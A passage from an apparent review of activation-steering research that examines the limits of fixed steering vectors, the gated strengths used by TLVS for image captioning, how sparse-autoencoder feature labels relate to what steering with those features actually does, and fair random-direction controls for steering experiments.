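A fixed vector contains no information about the particular question. This is easiest to see at the last layer. If the model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by that word's own vector u, and we ignore the final normalisation, steering changes the score by

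λ(u · v)

This amount is the same for every question, so a vector that makes "polar bear" more likely for a question about Greenland also makes it more likely for one about the Java Trench.

The same vector, added at an earlier layer, can affect different questions differently because later layers process it together with the hidden state. This can help the model use a fact it has already learned. But if nothing in the model connects Greenland with the polar bear, a fixed vector can't create the connection. The most it can usefully do is make the model answer "I don't know."

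Steering corrected some errors in the "didn't know" group, which could still fit this explanation. Some corrections could be lucky guesses. The group also probably includes facts that the model partly knows, because the test for knowledge isn't perfect. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would fail six independent attempts about 53% of the time.

The model had answered the questions in the "knew the answer" group correctly until the prompt changed, so any steering that weakened the new prompt's effect might restore the right answer. A comparison with random vectors would show whether the direction matters, but Simhi and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include them.

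Missing knowledge may also explain part of the null result in *Detection Without Correction*. GPT-2 Small answered only about one trivia question in eight correctly, so its weights probably didn't contain most of the answers.

#### What about images?

The facts in a caption come from the image features. The fixed TLVS direction can make a model use those features more, but it can't add an object that the image encoder missed. Methods that compute a vector for each image, such as VISTA, add information about that image, but this information comes from the same encoder and may contain the same mistakes.

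Researchers could separate caption errors by whether the model had the correct information, as Simhi and colleagues did for trivia. When a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image, they could ask the model directly whether the image contains one. If it answers no, it probably had the information but didn't use it in the caption. Steering should correct these errors more often than errors where the model answers yes.

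### Does a stronger push have more of the same effect?

A gate that varies the steering strength relies on the direction having a similar but weaker effect at lower strengths. For example, if a strength of 1 makes the model use the image more, a strength of 0.5 should also do so, but to a lesser degree. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this doesn't have to be true.

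Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. At one strength, for example, the model writes in a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task. Adding them together steers it towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt trained the vectors specifically to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary steering vectors do the same. Hewitt argues that trained vectors are no less natural than differences of averages, since averages of hidden states are odd objects too. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters, Hewitt says, should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these examples.

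The objection is weaker for TLVS because its refined vectors are also trained. Like Hewitt's training, the TLVS refinement loss rewards the wanted text and penalises changes to the model's other predictions. But Zhang and colleagues train the vectors at one constant strength, and the gate then applies them at strengths from about 0.1 to 1.5. The loss doesn't control the vectors' effects at strengths not used in training.

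This doesn't mean that the effect of TLVS vectors changes with strength, and the gate's good results suggest that any such problem isn't severe on average. Researchers could check this by steering the same captions at several constant strengths and measuring the probability of each invented and correct object. If the probability of an invented object falls at low strength but rises at moderate strength, the gate could cause errors at some steps.

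An on/off gate that always used the strength at which researchers had tested the vector would avoid the problem, and it could still choose which tokens to steer. When a method adds several vectors at the same place, researchers also need to test the combination, because vectors that work well separately could have an unexpected effect together.

### A label can describe a context, not an effect

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's features after the text in which they are most active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether these names also describe the effects of steering with those features.

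One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active in text where the model says it is an AI without feelings. If the feature caused these disclaimers, adding it should produce more of them, or at least not fewer. The table shows how often the model gave a disclaimer when asked about its identity, based on 96 answers at each steering strength.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
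| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Disclaimers became less common with steering in both directions. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. But much of this text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a strict repetition test, compared with 89 without steering.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B had a similar label but gave a cleaner result. Steering against it made the model speak as "we", raising the share of answers in this voice from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed about as varied as before. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further changes that left the text coherent. This doesn't show that such changes are rare, because steering strong enough to change Qwen's style already makes its text repetitive.

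The same confusion could affect TLVS. It labels hidden states "visually sensitive" if the model produced them at words that the image made much more or less likely. This doesn't establish that moving other hidden states towards these states makes the model use the image. Similarly, REVIS's plots show that groups of hidden states differ, but not what steering between them does.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether steering vectors contain the features for the concepts they are meant to represent. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. When Shukla broke the vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. A vector's effect on behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what it represents, although sparse autoencoders may also describe steering vectors poorly.

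#### Better controls

The steering-grid study also shows how to make a random control fair. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that removing three Qwen features together filled some recipes and instructions with meaningless codes. To check whether any equally large disturbance would do this, they tested 50 random directions at a strength that changed the length and angle of the hidden states by almost the same amount as removing the features did. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features removed, but only 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

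They also removed five other sets of three features, chosen to be active in ordinary instructions. None of the 360 answers contained the codes, although many were damaged in other ways. This is a stricter control than random vectors because the model uses these features.

The random directions also did harm, reducing the variety of the model's words by about a third. If researchers had compared steering only with no steering, that loss would have looked like an effect of the chosen features. These experiments used small models and didn't measure hallucination, but researchers could use the same controls for TLVS.

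Side effects are also easy to miss. Common checks for repeated words and very short answers found no problems in some steered Qwen text whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) warns that steering often makes models perform worse, and recommends testing steered models on small versions of general benchmarks and measuring their perplexity on good text. For captions, these tests would complement the controls for length, because a caption can stay the same length and still become repetitive.
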